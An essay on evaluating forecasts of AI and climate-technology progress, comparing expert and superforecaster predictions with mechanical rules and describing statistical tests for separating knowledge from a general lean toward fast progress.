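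The survey's respondents also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its own risk ratings for its models. The median forecast was a 60% chance of a higher rating for cybersecurity, 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and 65% for the ability of models to act autonomously. All three ratings rose. The median forecasts had an average squared error of (0.40² + 0.70² + 0.35²)/3, or 0.258. They easily beat a confident no-change rule but did no better than saying 50% every time, which would have scored 0.25. Three decisions by a single company are too few to support strong conclusions.

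Respondents could also give a range they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. On the five benchmarks, an average of 81% of these ranges contained it, which is much better than the energy experts managed. For revenue, the figure was only 58%. The benchmark result is weaker evidence than hundreds of separate successes would be, because everyone forecast the same five outcomes and only about a third of respondents gave usable ranges. But it suggests that people who followed AI closely had a realistic idea of how uncertain benchmark scores were.

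### Earlier contests

Forecasters did worse in an earlier contest. In 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist, had forecasters predict the best scores on four benchmarks a year ahead. On MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, they expected about 57% and the outcome was 68%. They underestimated progress on MATH, a set of competition problems, by even more. They had put almost no probability on results that high on either test. The outcomes on the other two benchmarks, both tests of computer vision, were ones they had considered unlikely but possible.

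A no-change rule would have done even worse than the forecasters on MMLU and MATH, because the forecasters expected some improvement. A trend rule would have had little data to extrapolate from, since MATH was only a few months old and MMLU about a year old. The fairest rule for comparison would have been a base rate for how much scores on new benchmarks improve in a year, but few earlier benchmarks measured anything similar.

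The forecasters' estimates in that contest were too low, but Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder, found no evidence of a lean in either direction when it analysed a tournament on AI progress run by Metaculus, a forecasting platform. For each question, it calculated the share of the forecast probability that lay below the actual outcome. These shares cluster near 1 if forecasts are consistently too low, and near 0 if they are consistently too high. Across all the questions, the shares were consistent with an even spread between 0 and 1.

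This doesn't show that the Metaculus forecasters could beat a rule, because a base-rate rule with suitably wide ranges would also produce an even spread, without separating the benchmarks that were about to improve from those that weren't.

Questions about milestones, such as when AI will win at a certain game, can also be hard to score. In a discussion of *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"*, readers disagreed about which milestones AI had reached. One pointed out that AlphaStar, which plays the strategy game StarCraft, could beat 99.8% of human players but not the champions. A rule that predicts no change was right about StarCraft if the milestone requires beating the champions, but wrong if beating very strong players is enough. A few such decisions could change whether the forecasters or the rule did better overall.

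The result also depends on which "uninformed" forecast the experts are compared with. When forecasters can only give probabilities of 10%, 50% or 90%, picking among the three at random gives an expected squared error of about 0.36, while always saying 50% gives 0.25. Experts who score 0.30 therefore do better than random guessing but worse than always saying 50%, which requires no more knowledge.

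### The cost of training the largest models

The XPT included forecasts of how much companies spend on training and how efficiently they train, two inputs to AI progress with existing trends. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* compares these forecasts with the values that Epoch AI put into a model of AI timelines in 2023. Epoch AI obtained its growth rates by extending historical trends. The table gives the efficiency rates as yearly percentages, converted from powers of ten.

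| Quantity | Superforecasters | Experts | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing cost of the largest training run | $35 million (2024) | $60 million (2024) | $60 million (2023) |
| Yearly growth in that cost | 6.4–11% | 5.7–19.5% | 34–91% |
| Yearly improvement in training efficiency | 23–58% | 41–70% | 62–347% |

The tournament's ranges come from participants' low and high forecasts, the 5th and 95th percentiles, for 2024 and later years. Epoch AI's are 80% intervals. For spending, even the growth in the experts' high forecasts was well below the bottom of Epoch AI's range. (The "experts" here include specialists in other risks, with AI specialists and people who study existential risk in general making up about two thirds.)

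The superforecasters' median forecast for the cost of the largest AI experiment by the end of 2024 was $35 million. Epoch AI estimates that one experiment had already cost $60 million in 2023. If that is right, the median was too low by a factor of at least 1.7.

However, Epoch AI's trend is not a fair baseline for these forecasters, because it drew on research published after the tournament closed. The participants' notes show what was available in October 2022. One team cited an older extrapolation, discussed by the research group AI Impacts, that put the cost of the largest training run at $0.2–1.5 billion in 2021 and about $200 billion by 2023–24. The team compared this with GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, which cost only about $4.6 million. Another team thought costs had stayed at around $10 million for several years, because AlphaZero, a game-playing system from 2017, and PaLM,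 a language model from 2022, were in the same range.

A mechanical forecast for 2024 could therefore have been $10 million or $200 billion, a 20,000-fold difference, depending on which trend it used. The participants' two medians fell between these figures, and both were much closer to Epoch AI's later estimate than either rule was. They had noticed that the steep trend had already failed, but still expected more growth than the flat trend implied. On this question, judgement seems to have beaten the rules available at the time, even though the participants' forecasts were too low.

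The forecasters' reasons for expecting slow growth were plausible at the time. Some mentioned cost-cutting at Meta and Google and the end of "easy money". Several pointed to Chinchilla, a DeepMind model whose results suggested that developers had been making their models too large for the available data, and one team inferred that GPT-4 wouldn't be much larger than Chinchilla. Others expected cheaper chips and better algorithms to reduce the need for spending. Participants who disagreed replied that rich companies were competing fiercely and would spend more once AI began to make money.

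The case for doubting the trend is much stronger over longer periods. Starting from $60 million in 2024, growth of 34% a year leads to about $120 billion by 2050, while growth of 91.4% leads to about $1.3 quadrillion, more than ten times the present output of the world economy. Extending a rule that works for two years to 26 can give absurd results, so the forecasters were right to expect growth to slow eventually, though they may have expected it too soon. The growth rates in the table cover the whole period to 2050, so we can't tell from them how much growth participants expected in the first few years.

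These differences greatly change longer forecasts. With Epoch AI's own inputs, its model gave a median date of 2036 for transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. The median moved to 2052 with the experts' forecasts and to 2065 with the superforecasters'. Growth in spending accounted for more of the difference than any other input. These dates show how sensitive the model is to its inputs. The participants' own forecasts for transformative AI were even later.

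### An efficiency trend that everyone could see

When forecasting training efficiency, the participants could see the past trend in a table OpenAI had published. It listed how much less computation was needed to match the accuracy of AlexNet, an image-recognition system from 2012. By May 2019, efficiency had improved 44-fold in about seven years, or roughly 72% a year.

Hadshar quotes one team's extrapolation, which starts from 44 times the efficiency of AlexNet. Four more years at the same pace would multiply that by 8.7, giving 382 times AlexNet's efficiency by 2024, and the figure would reach 9,768 by 2030. The team counted from 2020, although the last data point was from May 2019. Counting from May 2019 and doubling every 16 months, the rate another team used, gives about 800 by the end of 2024, twice as much from the same table.

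The forecasters tended to predict slower progress than this trend. Even the experts' high forecasts implied an improvement of about 70% a year between 2024 and 2030, just below the historical rate, and the superforecasters' high forecasts implied 58%. Some participants argued that such rapid growth usually falls back towards the average. Others suspected that researchers had lost interest in efficiency, or that image recognition would soon be good enough to need no further work.

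One participant noticed that OpenAI's table seemed to have received no outside submissions. If the question is resolved from the table and nobody updates it, the no-change forecast of 44 will be exactly right, even if researchers have made training far more efficient. A forecaster who predicted this would deserve credit for reading the question closely, but the no-change rule would score equally well without any knowledge of AI or the table.

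### The 2026 panel and METR's time horizons

The latest comparison concerns a quantity with a much better record. When the Forecasting Research Institute's panel forecast METR's 80% time horizon for the end of 2026, it started from 1.5 hours with about 8.4 months to go. The doubling time implied by a forecast is:

implied doubling time = 8.4 months / log₂(forecast / 1.5 hours)

The experts' median of 3.4 hours is 1.18 doublings above the starting value, which implies a doubling every 7.1 months. The table compares the medians with METR's January 2026 doubling times for the periods since 2019 and since 2023, which everyone on the panel could have looked up. For 2025 alone, Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* gives a doubling time of roughly 3.5 months.

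| Forecast or rule | Doubling time | Horizon at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| No-change | none | 1.5 hours |
| Public | 8.4 months | 3.0 hours |
| Experts | 7.1 months | 3.4 hours |
| Superforecasters | 6.9 months | 3.5 hours |
| Trend since 2019 | 6.5 months | 3.7 hours |
| Trend since 2023 | 4.3 months | 5.8 hours |
| Trend in 2025 | 3.5 months | 7.9 hours |

With slightly later data, the doubling time since 2023 is 4.2 months, which gives exactly two doublings and a forecast of 6 hours. These trends are for the 50% horizon, so applying them to the 80% horizon assumes that both horizons grow at the same rate.

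All three medians were below every trend line, but those of the experts and superforecasters were close to the slowest one. These two groups may have extended the whole series since 2019, or used the faster recent trend and expected it to slow down. We can't tell which from the medians. At about the same time, people who had studied timelines closely were becoming more confident in rapid progress. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo had moved his median date for AI that could replace a company's human software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months.

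On 8 May, shortly before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes, which was already higher than the public's median forecast for the end of the year. Reaching the experts' median required a further rise of only 10%, which over the remaining 237 days would be a doubling time of nearly five years.

Many panelists had probably answered before the new measurement of 8 May, so it would be unfair to treat the experts' median as a forecast of near-stagnation. The measurement also changes the rules' forecasts. Starting from 3.1 hours on that date, the trend since 2019 gives 7.2 hours for the end of the year and the trend since 2023 gives 10.9. Some of the jump could be due to chance in the measurement, in which case the original forecasts of 3.7 and 5.8 hours would be safer. But a fair comparison has to give the panel and the rule the same starting value, or the rule will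 win simply because it uses newer data.

On the original starting value, the panel has already beaten the no-change rule, as long as METR doesn't revise its measurement sharply downwards. The outcome against the trend lines is still open. The experts forecast 3.4 hours and the trend since 2023 gives 5.8 hours, so the experts will beat that trend if the final value is below 4.4 hours, the halfway point on a logarithmic scale. Against the slower trend since 2019, the halfway point is about 3.5 hours, and a small difference in METR's measurement could decide the winner. Whether the question's rules allow results from the longer tasks that METR has since added could also decide it.

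## What does a rule that always predicts fast progress show?

The XPT's AI questions, on which the experts beat the superforecasters, are a natural place to try the always-predict-fast rule. Anyone could have followed the rule without reading the questions, but its score depends on exactly how the scorer defines it.

### Three versions of the rule

The fixed-share version puts 70% probability on the fastest range, as in the first section's benchmark example. On a yes-or-no question, it puts 70% on the answer that means faster progress. Its forecast depends on where the organiser draws the ranges. In the benchmark example, the top range began at a score of 75%. If it had begun at 95%, the same rule would have put 70% probability on a nearly perfect score.

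The 90th-percentile version copies the value that the group under study gives only a 10% chance of exceeding. In the same example, the slow group gave a 10% chance to scores of 75% and above, so its 90th percentile was 75%. The fast group's was about 94%, if it spread the 40% that it gave the top range evenly between 75% and 100%. This version moves further from the group's median on questions where the group is unsure, so it depends partly on what the group knows and isn't strictly mechanical. "90th percentile" could also mean the central forecast of someone more optimistic than 90% of the group, which is usually a different number, so the scorer should write down which one is meant.

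The constant-multiple version multiplies the change that the trend line predicts by a fixed number. If the score is 40% and the trend line predicts 55%, a multiple of two doubles the rise from 15 points to 30, so the rule predicts 70%. When the trend is flat, this version predicts no change, but the shifted trend-line rule still adds its usual amount.

| Forecast | Predicted score | Miss if outcome is 80% | Miss if outcome is 50% |
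|---|---|---|---|
| Trend line | 55% | 25 points | 5 points |
| Twice the trend | 70% | 10 points | 20 points |
| Slow group's 90th percentile | 75% | 5 points | 25 points |
| Fast group's 90th percentile | 94% | 14 points | 44 points |

The scorer has to choose the version of the rule, and the number in it, before the outcomes are known, because a multiple of the trend chosen afterwards can fit any single outcome exactly. Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon was 2.4 doublings above Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, whereas the seven-month trend had predicted 1.3, so the best-fitting multiple was 1.8. The best-fitting multiple was 1.2 for a question about nearly the same week, on the highest horizon METR had published by 30 November 2025.

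AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* contains a real example of progress that was slightly faster than one fast forecast and about a third slower than another. AI 2027 is a scenario, published in April 2025, in which AI systems take over AI research and progress becomes extremely fast. After that, METR's 80% time horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace of a central trajectory from the project's April 2025 model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the trajectory that the project had originally put on its graph, which contained an error.

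The scorer also has to say in advance which direction counts as fast progress. Fast progress means a lower cost of hydrogen and higher benchmark scores, but the direction isn't obvious for the share of Americans who call technology the country's biggest problem. A scorer who chose that direction after seeing the answer could make the rule right or wrong.

Much like Tetlock's contemporary base rate, a rule tuned with hindsight has one legitimate use, which is to show the best score a forecaster could have achieved by leaning the same way on every question. A group that beats it must have varied its forecasts from question to question in a useful way. Losing to it means very little, because nobody could have known the best setting in advance.

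### Four fast outcomes in the XPT

Four of the XPT's AI questions ended in fast progress. Three concerned scores on MATH, MMLU and QuALITY, a test of answering questions about long texts. The fourth asked when an AI system would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, and AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the two groups gave these probabilities to what happened:

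| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The simplest way to score these forecasts is to treat each outcome as a yes-or-no event that happened, and to square the gap between the probability and 1. For the experts this gives

(0.786² + 0.750² + 0.565² + 0.914²) / 4 = 0.58

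and the same sum for the superforecasters gives 0.82. The experts clearly did better. But a rule that gave each event 50% would have scored 0.25, far better than both, and any constant probability above 24% would have beaten the experts.

That comparison favors the rule far too much, because the outcomes themselves define the events. If the question is whether the MATH score would be at least as high as it turned out to be, the answer is yes by construction. Suppose a perfectly calibrated forecaster gives probabilities for every possible score. The outcome is equally likely to fall at any percentile of the forecast, so the probability given to a score at least that high is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%. The average squared error is then one third. Always answering 50% would score 0.25 and beat perfect calibration, so the 50% rule is an absurd standard of skill. A score of 0.33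 is a fairer reference point, and both groups did worse than that, the superforecasters by a wide margin.

Treating the outcomes as yes-or-no events also ignores how each forecaster spread the remaining probability. Two people may both have given the actual MATH score a 20% chance, while one put the remaining 80% just below it and the other put it on hardly any improvement. They get the same score here, although the first forecast was much better. The ranked probability score would give the first forecast a better score, if the scorer had the full distributions.

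It is easy to pick 50% in 2025, when the answers are known, and 90% would have done even better, with an error of 0.01. In 2022, a forecaster with no information wouldn't necessarily have chosen 50%. If the Olympiad question had allowed any year from 2022 to 2050, equal chances for all 29 years would have put only 14% on a gold medal by the end of 2025. Someone who gave 50% to every dramatic event in the tournament would also have had larger errors on other questions, since many of them asked about unlikely events that didn't happen. For each of those, 50% has an error of 0.25, while 2% has an error of 0.0004.

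On these four questions, the experts' forecasts look very much like the superforecasters' forecasts shifted toward faster progress by a fixed amount. Adding 1.24 to each of the superforecasters' forecasts on the log-odds scale turns them into 26%, 21%, 46% and 7%, while the experts' actual forecasts were 21%, 25%, 44% and 9%. The shifted forecasts score 0.58, the same as the experts'.

Four questions are too few to settle the matter, especially as the size of the shift comes from the experts' own forecasts. The experts may also have had a good reason to predict faster progress. If they understood why language models in general were about to improve, they would have been right to raise all four probabilities, and the result would look exactly like a disposition to predict fast progress. Brier's forecaster who knew that the whole period would be wet was in the same position.

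### Two slow outcomes

The XPT also asked about climate technology, where progress was much slower than the forecasters expected. The Forecasting Research Institute gives these medians for 2024:

| Question | Superforecasters | Experts | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, per kilogram | $4.50 | $3.50 | $7.50 |
| Carbon dioxide captured directly from the air, million tonnes a year | 0.32 | 0.60 | 0.01 |

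The experts again forecast faster progress than the superforecasters, but this time they were less accurate, with 1.8 times the superforecasters' squared error on hydrogen and 3.6 times on carbon capture.

The experts forecast faster progress than the superforecasters on all six questions, so they were bound to be closer on the four where progress outran both groups' forecasts and further off on the two where it fell short of both. A shared lean towards fast progress predicts this pattern. Experts who knew which technologies were about to advance should have forecast faster progress than the superforecasters on AI and slower progress on hydrogen and carbon capture.

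If the direction of disagreement were a coin toss on each question, all six would go the same way about 3% of the time. The evidence is weaker than that figure suggests, because the four AI questions are closely related and the Institute chose to discuss these results for being surprising. A proper count would include every resolved question on which "fast" and "slow" have a clear meaning.

The biggest weakness of the comparison is that the "experts" were probably not the same people in both fields. The Institute compared superforecasters with experts working within their own fields, so AI specialists mostly made one set of forecasts and climate specialists the other. Nobody has shown that any individual leaned toward fast progress in both. Perhaps people who believe in a technology are more likely to make a career of it, in which case each field would be too hopeful about its own technology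 and quite realistic about everyone else's. That would also fit Tetlock's specialists, who overpredicted change in the countries they knew best. If the AI specialists were no more optimistic about hydrogen than the superforecasters, that would be evidence against a general lean toward fast progress.

Another possible explanation is that the AI experts knew something useful for forecasting their own field and the climate experts didn't. The price of hydrogen depends on energy prices and public policy as well as on technology, so a good engineer could easily misjudge it.

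Some evidence suggests that AI specialists, at least, don't have a fixed bias toward predicting fast or slow progress. Sarma and colleagues report that machine-learning researchers became better calibrated by the second year of Jacob Steinhardt's benchmark forecasts, while superforecasters kept underestimating progress. Steinhardt's own second-year forecasts were close on both main benchmarks. The MATH result fell slightly below his median, at the 41st percentile of his distribution, and the MMLU result slightly above it, at the 66th. A fixed rule can't improve in this way. But the researchers may simply have raised all their forecasts after seeing that progress was faster than they had expected. Two benchmarks are too few to tell whether they did that or came to understand each benchmark better.

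Predicting fast progress in green technology doesn't always lose either. An optimist who would have beaten the energy experts described earlier could have lost on hydrogen in 2024 with the same outlook.

### AI questions on which fast forecasts lost

AI and climate technology have different experts, which complicates comparisons between the two fields. Comparing questions within AI avoids some of this problem, and the optimists have been wrong on a few of those questions.

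The clearest case is a randomised trial by METR of whether AI tools make software developers faster. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers who had worked on large open-source projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly chose which tasks allowed AI tools. On those tasks, developers mostly used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

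Before seeing any results, 34 economics experts and 54 machine-learning experts predicted how allowing AI would change the time tasks took. The machine-learning group included people from leading AI companies. All of the experts had a detailed description of the study and the projects, and they earned up to $50 or $100 for accuracy. Allowing AI made the tasks take 19% longer. The table gives the squared error of each forecast, with a 19% increase counted as 0.19.

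| Forecast | Predicted change in time | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Economics experts | −39% | 0.34 |
| Machine-learning experts | −38% | 0.32 |
| The developers | −24% | 0.18 |
| No change | 0% | 0.04 |

A forecast of no change had about one ninth of the machine-learning experts' error. The two groups of experts had very different training but made almost the same forecast, which suggests that neither relied on much specialist knowledge. They may have used a base rate. Becker and colleagues cite two earlier experiments on simpler coding tasks, in which AI reduced completion times by 56% and 21%, an average of 38.5%. The match may be a coincidence, but if the experts did use this base rate, their mistake was to choose the wrong class of cases, and a mechanical base-rate rule would have made the same mistake.

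This is still only one outcome, however many people forecast it. The setting was also unusual, because the developers knew their huge codebases extremely well and used tools from early 2025. The paper warns against concluding that AI doesn't help in other settings, or that later systems wouldn't help in this one. The trial does show that experts who expected a large effect from AI could be wrong, even while benchmark scores were climbing quickly.

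The developers expected AI to save them time on average, but it slowed them down, and afterwards they still estimated that it had saved them 20%. Yet they had some idea of where AI would help. The slowdown shrank steadily as the predicted saving grew, and AI didn't slow them down on the tasks with the largest predicted savings, of a third or more. The trial was too small for firm conclusions about subsets of tasks, but if the pattern is real, the developers were strongly biased towards expecting savings and could still judge which tasks AI would help with most. A constant forecast of no change is closer to the average effect than their forecasts were, but it can't rank the tasks.

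Benchmarks have disappointed fast forecasts too. In the first year of Steinhardt's contest, forecasters expected 12.7% on MATH and the outcome was 50.3%. On a test of whether image-recognition systems can withstand pictures altered to fool them, they expected 70.4% and got 66.6%. A forecaster who had learned from MATH to raise every forecast would have made that one worse. (The 50.3% result came out on the very day the question closed, so a one-day delay would have changed the MATH outcome as well.)

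The median forecasts in the 2025 survey also erred in both directions. A few respondents expected more than 5% of Americans to name technology as the country's biggest problem, partly because they foresaw trouble in the job market, but the outcome was 0.625%. On this mixed set of questions, expecting faster progress didn't improve accuracy. In Epoch AI's analysis, respondents who expected human-level AI later did slightly better, though the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

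The AI 2027 scenario also had mixed results. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the scenario's $18 billion, but the company's valuation and scores on SWE-bench lagged behind the scenario's pace. One respondent to the 2025 survey reported being too optimistic about nearly every benchmark and far too cautious about revenue. People like that have at least two separate leanings, one about how well AI systems do on tests and one about how fast the business grows, and a rule that always predicts fast progress copies neither well.

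### The rule that nothing changes

Everything said about the fast rule applies in reverse to the no-change rule, which also has several versions. It can put a fixed share on the slowest range, copy the group's 10th percentile, or take a fraction of the trend, such as half or none of it. The scorer also has to choose the version and the date of the starting value in advance.

On the XPT's four AI outcomes, a rule that gave each fast outcome 10% would have scored 0.81. The superforecasters scored 0.82, so their forecasts were about as accurate as simply assuming that dramatic AI progress was unlikely. Their knowledge of the individual benchmarks did not detectably improve their score. On carbon capture, a forecast of zero would have missed by 0.01 million tonnes, compared with 0.31 for the superforecasters and 0.59 for the experts.

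So the superforecasters' smaller errors on climate technology deserve as much suspicion as the experts' smaller errors on AI. The superforecasters may have understood why hydrogen would stay expensive, or they may have been cautious about everything, which reduces errors only when progress is slow. It is inconsistent to dismiss the experts' success on AI as a lucky tendency to predict fast progress and then cite the hydrogen forecasts as evidence of the superforecasters' good judgement.

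### Why the outcomes have to be mixed

When every outcome in a set is fast, the score contains no reward for telling questions apart. If all the events happened, the average squared error splits exactly into two parts:

average squared error = (1 − average probability)² + variance of the probabilities

The first part of the score depends only on the average forecast. The second part, the variation between forecasts, can only make the score worse. The experts' average probability for the four AI outcomes was 24.6%, which gives 0.568, and the variation between their forecasts adds 0.016, for a total of 0.584. They would have scored better by giving 24.6% to all four outcomes, even though it was sensible to judge an Olympiad gold less likely than a high score on QuALITY.

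An invented example shows how forecasters would score under other sets of outcomes. A knowledgeable group gives 70% to events that will happen and 30% to events that won't. Two other groups know nothing about individual questions. One gives every fast outcome 80% and the other gives 20%. Each entry is a group's average squared error.

| Forecaster | All outcomes fast | All outcomes slow | Half of each |
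|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledgeable group | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Always 80% | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.34 |
| Always 20% | 0.64 | 0.04 | 0.34 |
| Always 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

With only fast outcomes or only slow ones, an ignorant group comes first. The knowledgeable group wins only when the set contains both.

Choosing questions by their outcomes causes the same problem even when the full set was well balanced. Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015), in *Forecaster's Dilemma*, demonstrated this with 10,000 simulated outcomes that followed a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. One forecaster knew part of what determined each outcome and used it correctly. An "extremist" had the same information but added 2.5 to every forecast. Over all the outcomes, the first forecaster had an average squared error of 0.67 and the extremist 6.96. Among the highest 5% of outcomes,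 the first forecaster's error was 2.12 and the extremist's was 1.61, so anyone who looked only at those cases would have picked the worse forecaster.

Public discussion of AI forecasts often works like that, because it focuses on the field's biggest surprises, which are selected by outcome. People who predicted an Olympiad gold by 2025 deserve some credit, but how much depends on what else they predicted. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) recommends grouping forecasts by the prediction and then averaging the outcomes in each group. For the XPT, that would mean collecting every event to which the experts gave, for example, a 20 to 30% chance, and counting how many happened. If about a quarter did, the experts' forecasts in that range weren't biased toward fast or slow progress. If half did, the experts underestimated how fast progress would be.

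The organiser therefore has to build a suitable mix into the questions when writing them, because picking equal numbers of fast and slow outcomes afterwards would be another selection by outcome. The organiser could set each threshold at the trend line's median forecast, so that both answers are equally likely under the rule. In a period of general acceleration, most benchmarks would still finish above their thresholds, so the set also needs quantities that don't all rise together, such as revenue, effects on productivity, resistance to attack and public opinion. Spreading the questions over several years would help too, since a fast year may precede a slow one.

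Above all, the same people should answer every question. Otherwise, a difference between the answers on AI and climate technology may only reflect that two different groups of specialists gave them.

Some existing surveys do part of this. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* invites people to predict benchmark scores, revenue, how much AI speeds up work, and public opinion, and it records their forecasts before the outcomes are known. But respondents may skip any question, so a scorer would have to compare people only on the questions they all answered.

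The XPT's next questions resolve in 2030 and cover the cost of hydrogen, carbon capture, the share of electricity from solar and wind, and several measures of AI. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The experts gave this a 9% chance and the superforecasters 1%, so the experts again predicted faster progress. There is still time to write down an always-predict-fast rule and score it against these forecasts.

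## How can a test separate knowledge from a general lean towards fast progress?

Scoring a rule that always predicts fast progress shows whether a lean alone could have won, but not whether the winning group also had knowledge. Economists have worked on a similar problem since the 1970s, testing whether one set of forecasts adds anything to another. Their tests can be applied to AI with a few changes.

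An invented example with six questions is enough to try all of these tests. Each question is about something that grows by doubling, such as a time horizon. A departure is how far the outcome or a group's forecast is from the trend line's forecast, measured in doublings. If the trend line predicts 4 hours and the outcome is 8, the outcome's departure is 1.0. Group A always forecasts 0.6 doublings above the trend, so it would forecast about 6.1 hours where the trend line predicts 4. Group B forecasts above the trend on some questions and below it on others.

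| Question | Outcome's departure | Group A's departure | Group B's departure | Trend's squared error | A's squared error | B's squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | −0.3 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.64 | 0.04 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.0 | 0.6 | −0.5 | 0.00 | 0.36 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 1.44 | 0.36 | 0.25 |
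| 6 | 0.4 | 0.6 | −0.1 | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.25 |
| Average | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.547 | 0.187 | 0.25 |

Group A wins with the lowest average error, even though it treated all six questions alike and Group B put all six outcomes in the right order. B's forecasts were each too low by exactly 0.5, so adding 0.5 to them would have given a perfect score. Real forecasts are never this tidy, but a good test should at least tell these two groups apart.

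### Paired score differences

The simplest test subtracts one forecaster's error from the other's on each question, and asks whether the average difference is larger than luck would usually produce. Pairing helps because some questions are hard for everyone, and the subtraction removes much of that shared difficulty. With n questions, the test statistic is:

t = average difference / (s / √n)

Here s is the standard deviation of the differences. Subtracting A's squared errors from the trend line's gives 0.84, −0.12, 0.60, −0.36, 1.08 and 0.12. The average is 0.36 and s is 0.57, so t is 1.55. If A and the trend line were equally accurate in the long run, a difference at least this large, in either direction, would occur about 18% of the time. For A's lead over B, t is 1.07 and the probability is about 33%. Six questions are too few even to establish that A is better than the trend line, although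 A's error was only a third as large.

The Diebold–Mariano test, which Francis Diebold and Roberto Mariano published in 1995, extends this method to forecasts whose errors may be related over time. The review *Forecasting* (2020) notes that it needs very few assumptions and works with many ways of scoring. Relatedness matters when the questions follow a single series. Suppose a panel forecasts METR's time horizon every quarter, always two quarters ahead. Two consecutive forecasts then share a quarter, and a surprise in that quarter affects both. The test replaces s² with a long-run variance:

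V = c₀ + 2 × (c₁ + … + cₕ₋₁)

Here c₀ is the variance of the differences, c₁ is the covariance between neighbouring differences, and so on, and h is how many periods ahead the forecast is. If the questions are independent, only c₀ remains, and the usual small-sample correction then gives the t above.

Harvey, Leybourne and Whitehouse (2017), in *Forecast Evaluation Tests and Negative Long-run Variance Estimates in Small Samples*, showed that V often comes out negative when the sample is small and the forecasts look several periods ahead. This would happen in the invented example if the six questions were consecutive quarters and h were 2. Comparing A with the trend line would then give c₀ = 0.269 and c₁ = −0.202, so V would be −0.134. There would be no test statistic, because a negative number has no real square root. Scorers can use other estimates of V that are always positive, but with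 series as short as those in AI, I would be wary of the result whichever estimate they used.

Even with a thousand questions, a paired test would show only that A's error is lower than the trend line's. A would pass the test without any knowledge specific to any question.

### The shifted trend line in use

Group A's forecasts depart from the trend line by 0.6 on average. Shifting the trend line by 0.6 reproduces them exactly, so both have an error of 0.187. Group B's average departure is only 0.1, and a trend line shifted by that amount has an error of 0.437, well above B's 0.25.

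The same comparison splits each group's gain over the plain trend line into two parts. Write g for the group's departures and o for the outcomes' departures. Then:

gain over the trend = [2 × mean(g) × mean(o) − mean(g)²] + [2 × cov(g, o) − var(g)]

The part in the first brackets depends only on averages, so it measures what the group gained by leaning. The rest depends on how the departures vary from question to question, and it equals the group's lead over its own shifted trend line. It is positive only if the departures follow the outcomes closely enough to offset the error that their variation adds.

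| | Gain from leaning | Gain from telling questions apart | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 0.360 | 0 | 0.360 |
| Group B | 0.110 | 0.187 | 0.297 |

The scorer should estimate the shift from the group's forecasts on other questions. If there were only one question, a shift taken from the group's own forecast would reproduce that forecast, and every group would tie with its rule. Using six questions reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Group A might have known that these six quantities in particular were about to speed up, and a shift calculated from the same forecasts would build that knowledge into the rule, so the comparison wouldn't show it. If A also added 0.6 to the trend for other quantities that then stayed on trend, the shift is still 0.6, and A gets no credit for knowing where progress would be fast. If A added nothing on those other questions, the shift is zero,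 so the rule is the plain trend line and A beats it.

Using the outcomes to choose the shift is worse. The best constant for these six questions is 0.6, the outcomes' average departure, which gives the rule an error of 0.187, lower than B's. But nobody could have calculated it in advance. If the scorer instead leaves out each question in turn and uses the average departure of the other five outcomes as the shift, the rule's error rises to 0.269 and B narrowly beats it. Even this version gives the rule an unfair advantage, because the other five outcomes came from the same fast period.

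The correction to Group B's forecasts needs the same care. Adding 0.5 makes them perfect, but that figure comes from the answers. If B had been too low by 0.2 on an earlier set of questions, adding 0.2 would leave an error of 0.3 on each question, or 0.09 when squared, which is still half of A's. If B had been too high by 0.2 on the earlier set, subtracting 0.2 would raise the squared error to 0.49. B's ability to rank the questions is useful either way, but turning it into accurate forecasts requires a lean that stays fairly stable.

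### Correlating the departures

A more direct test asks whether the group went furthest above the trend where the outcomes did. The usual measure is the correlation between the two sets of departures:

r = cov(g, o) / √(var(g) × var(o))

For Group B, the correlation r is 1. For Group A it is undefined, because A's departures never vary and the formula divides by zero. A random ordering of the six questions would be completely right about once in 720 attempts, so B's result would be unlikely to be luck if the questions were independent. Six questions aren't much use for less perfect forecasts, because the correlation has to be above about 0.81 to be statistically significant.

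The correlation has to use departures from the trend line, because the forecasts themselves will almost certainly correlate with the outcomes. Even a group that copied the trend line would get a high correlation if the line was fairly accurate. Departures in different units also need a common scale before they can be combined. A reasonable choice is to divide each one by the trend rule's typical past error on that kind of question.

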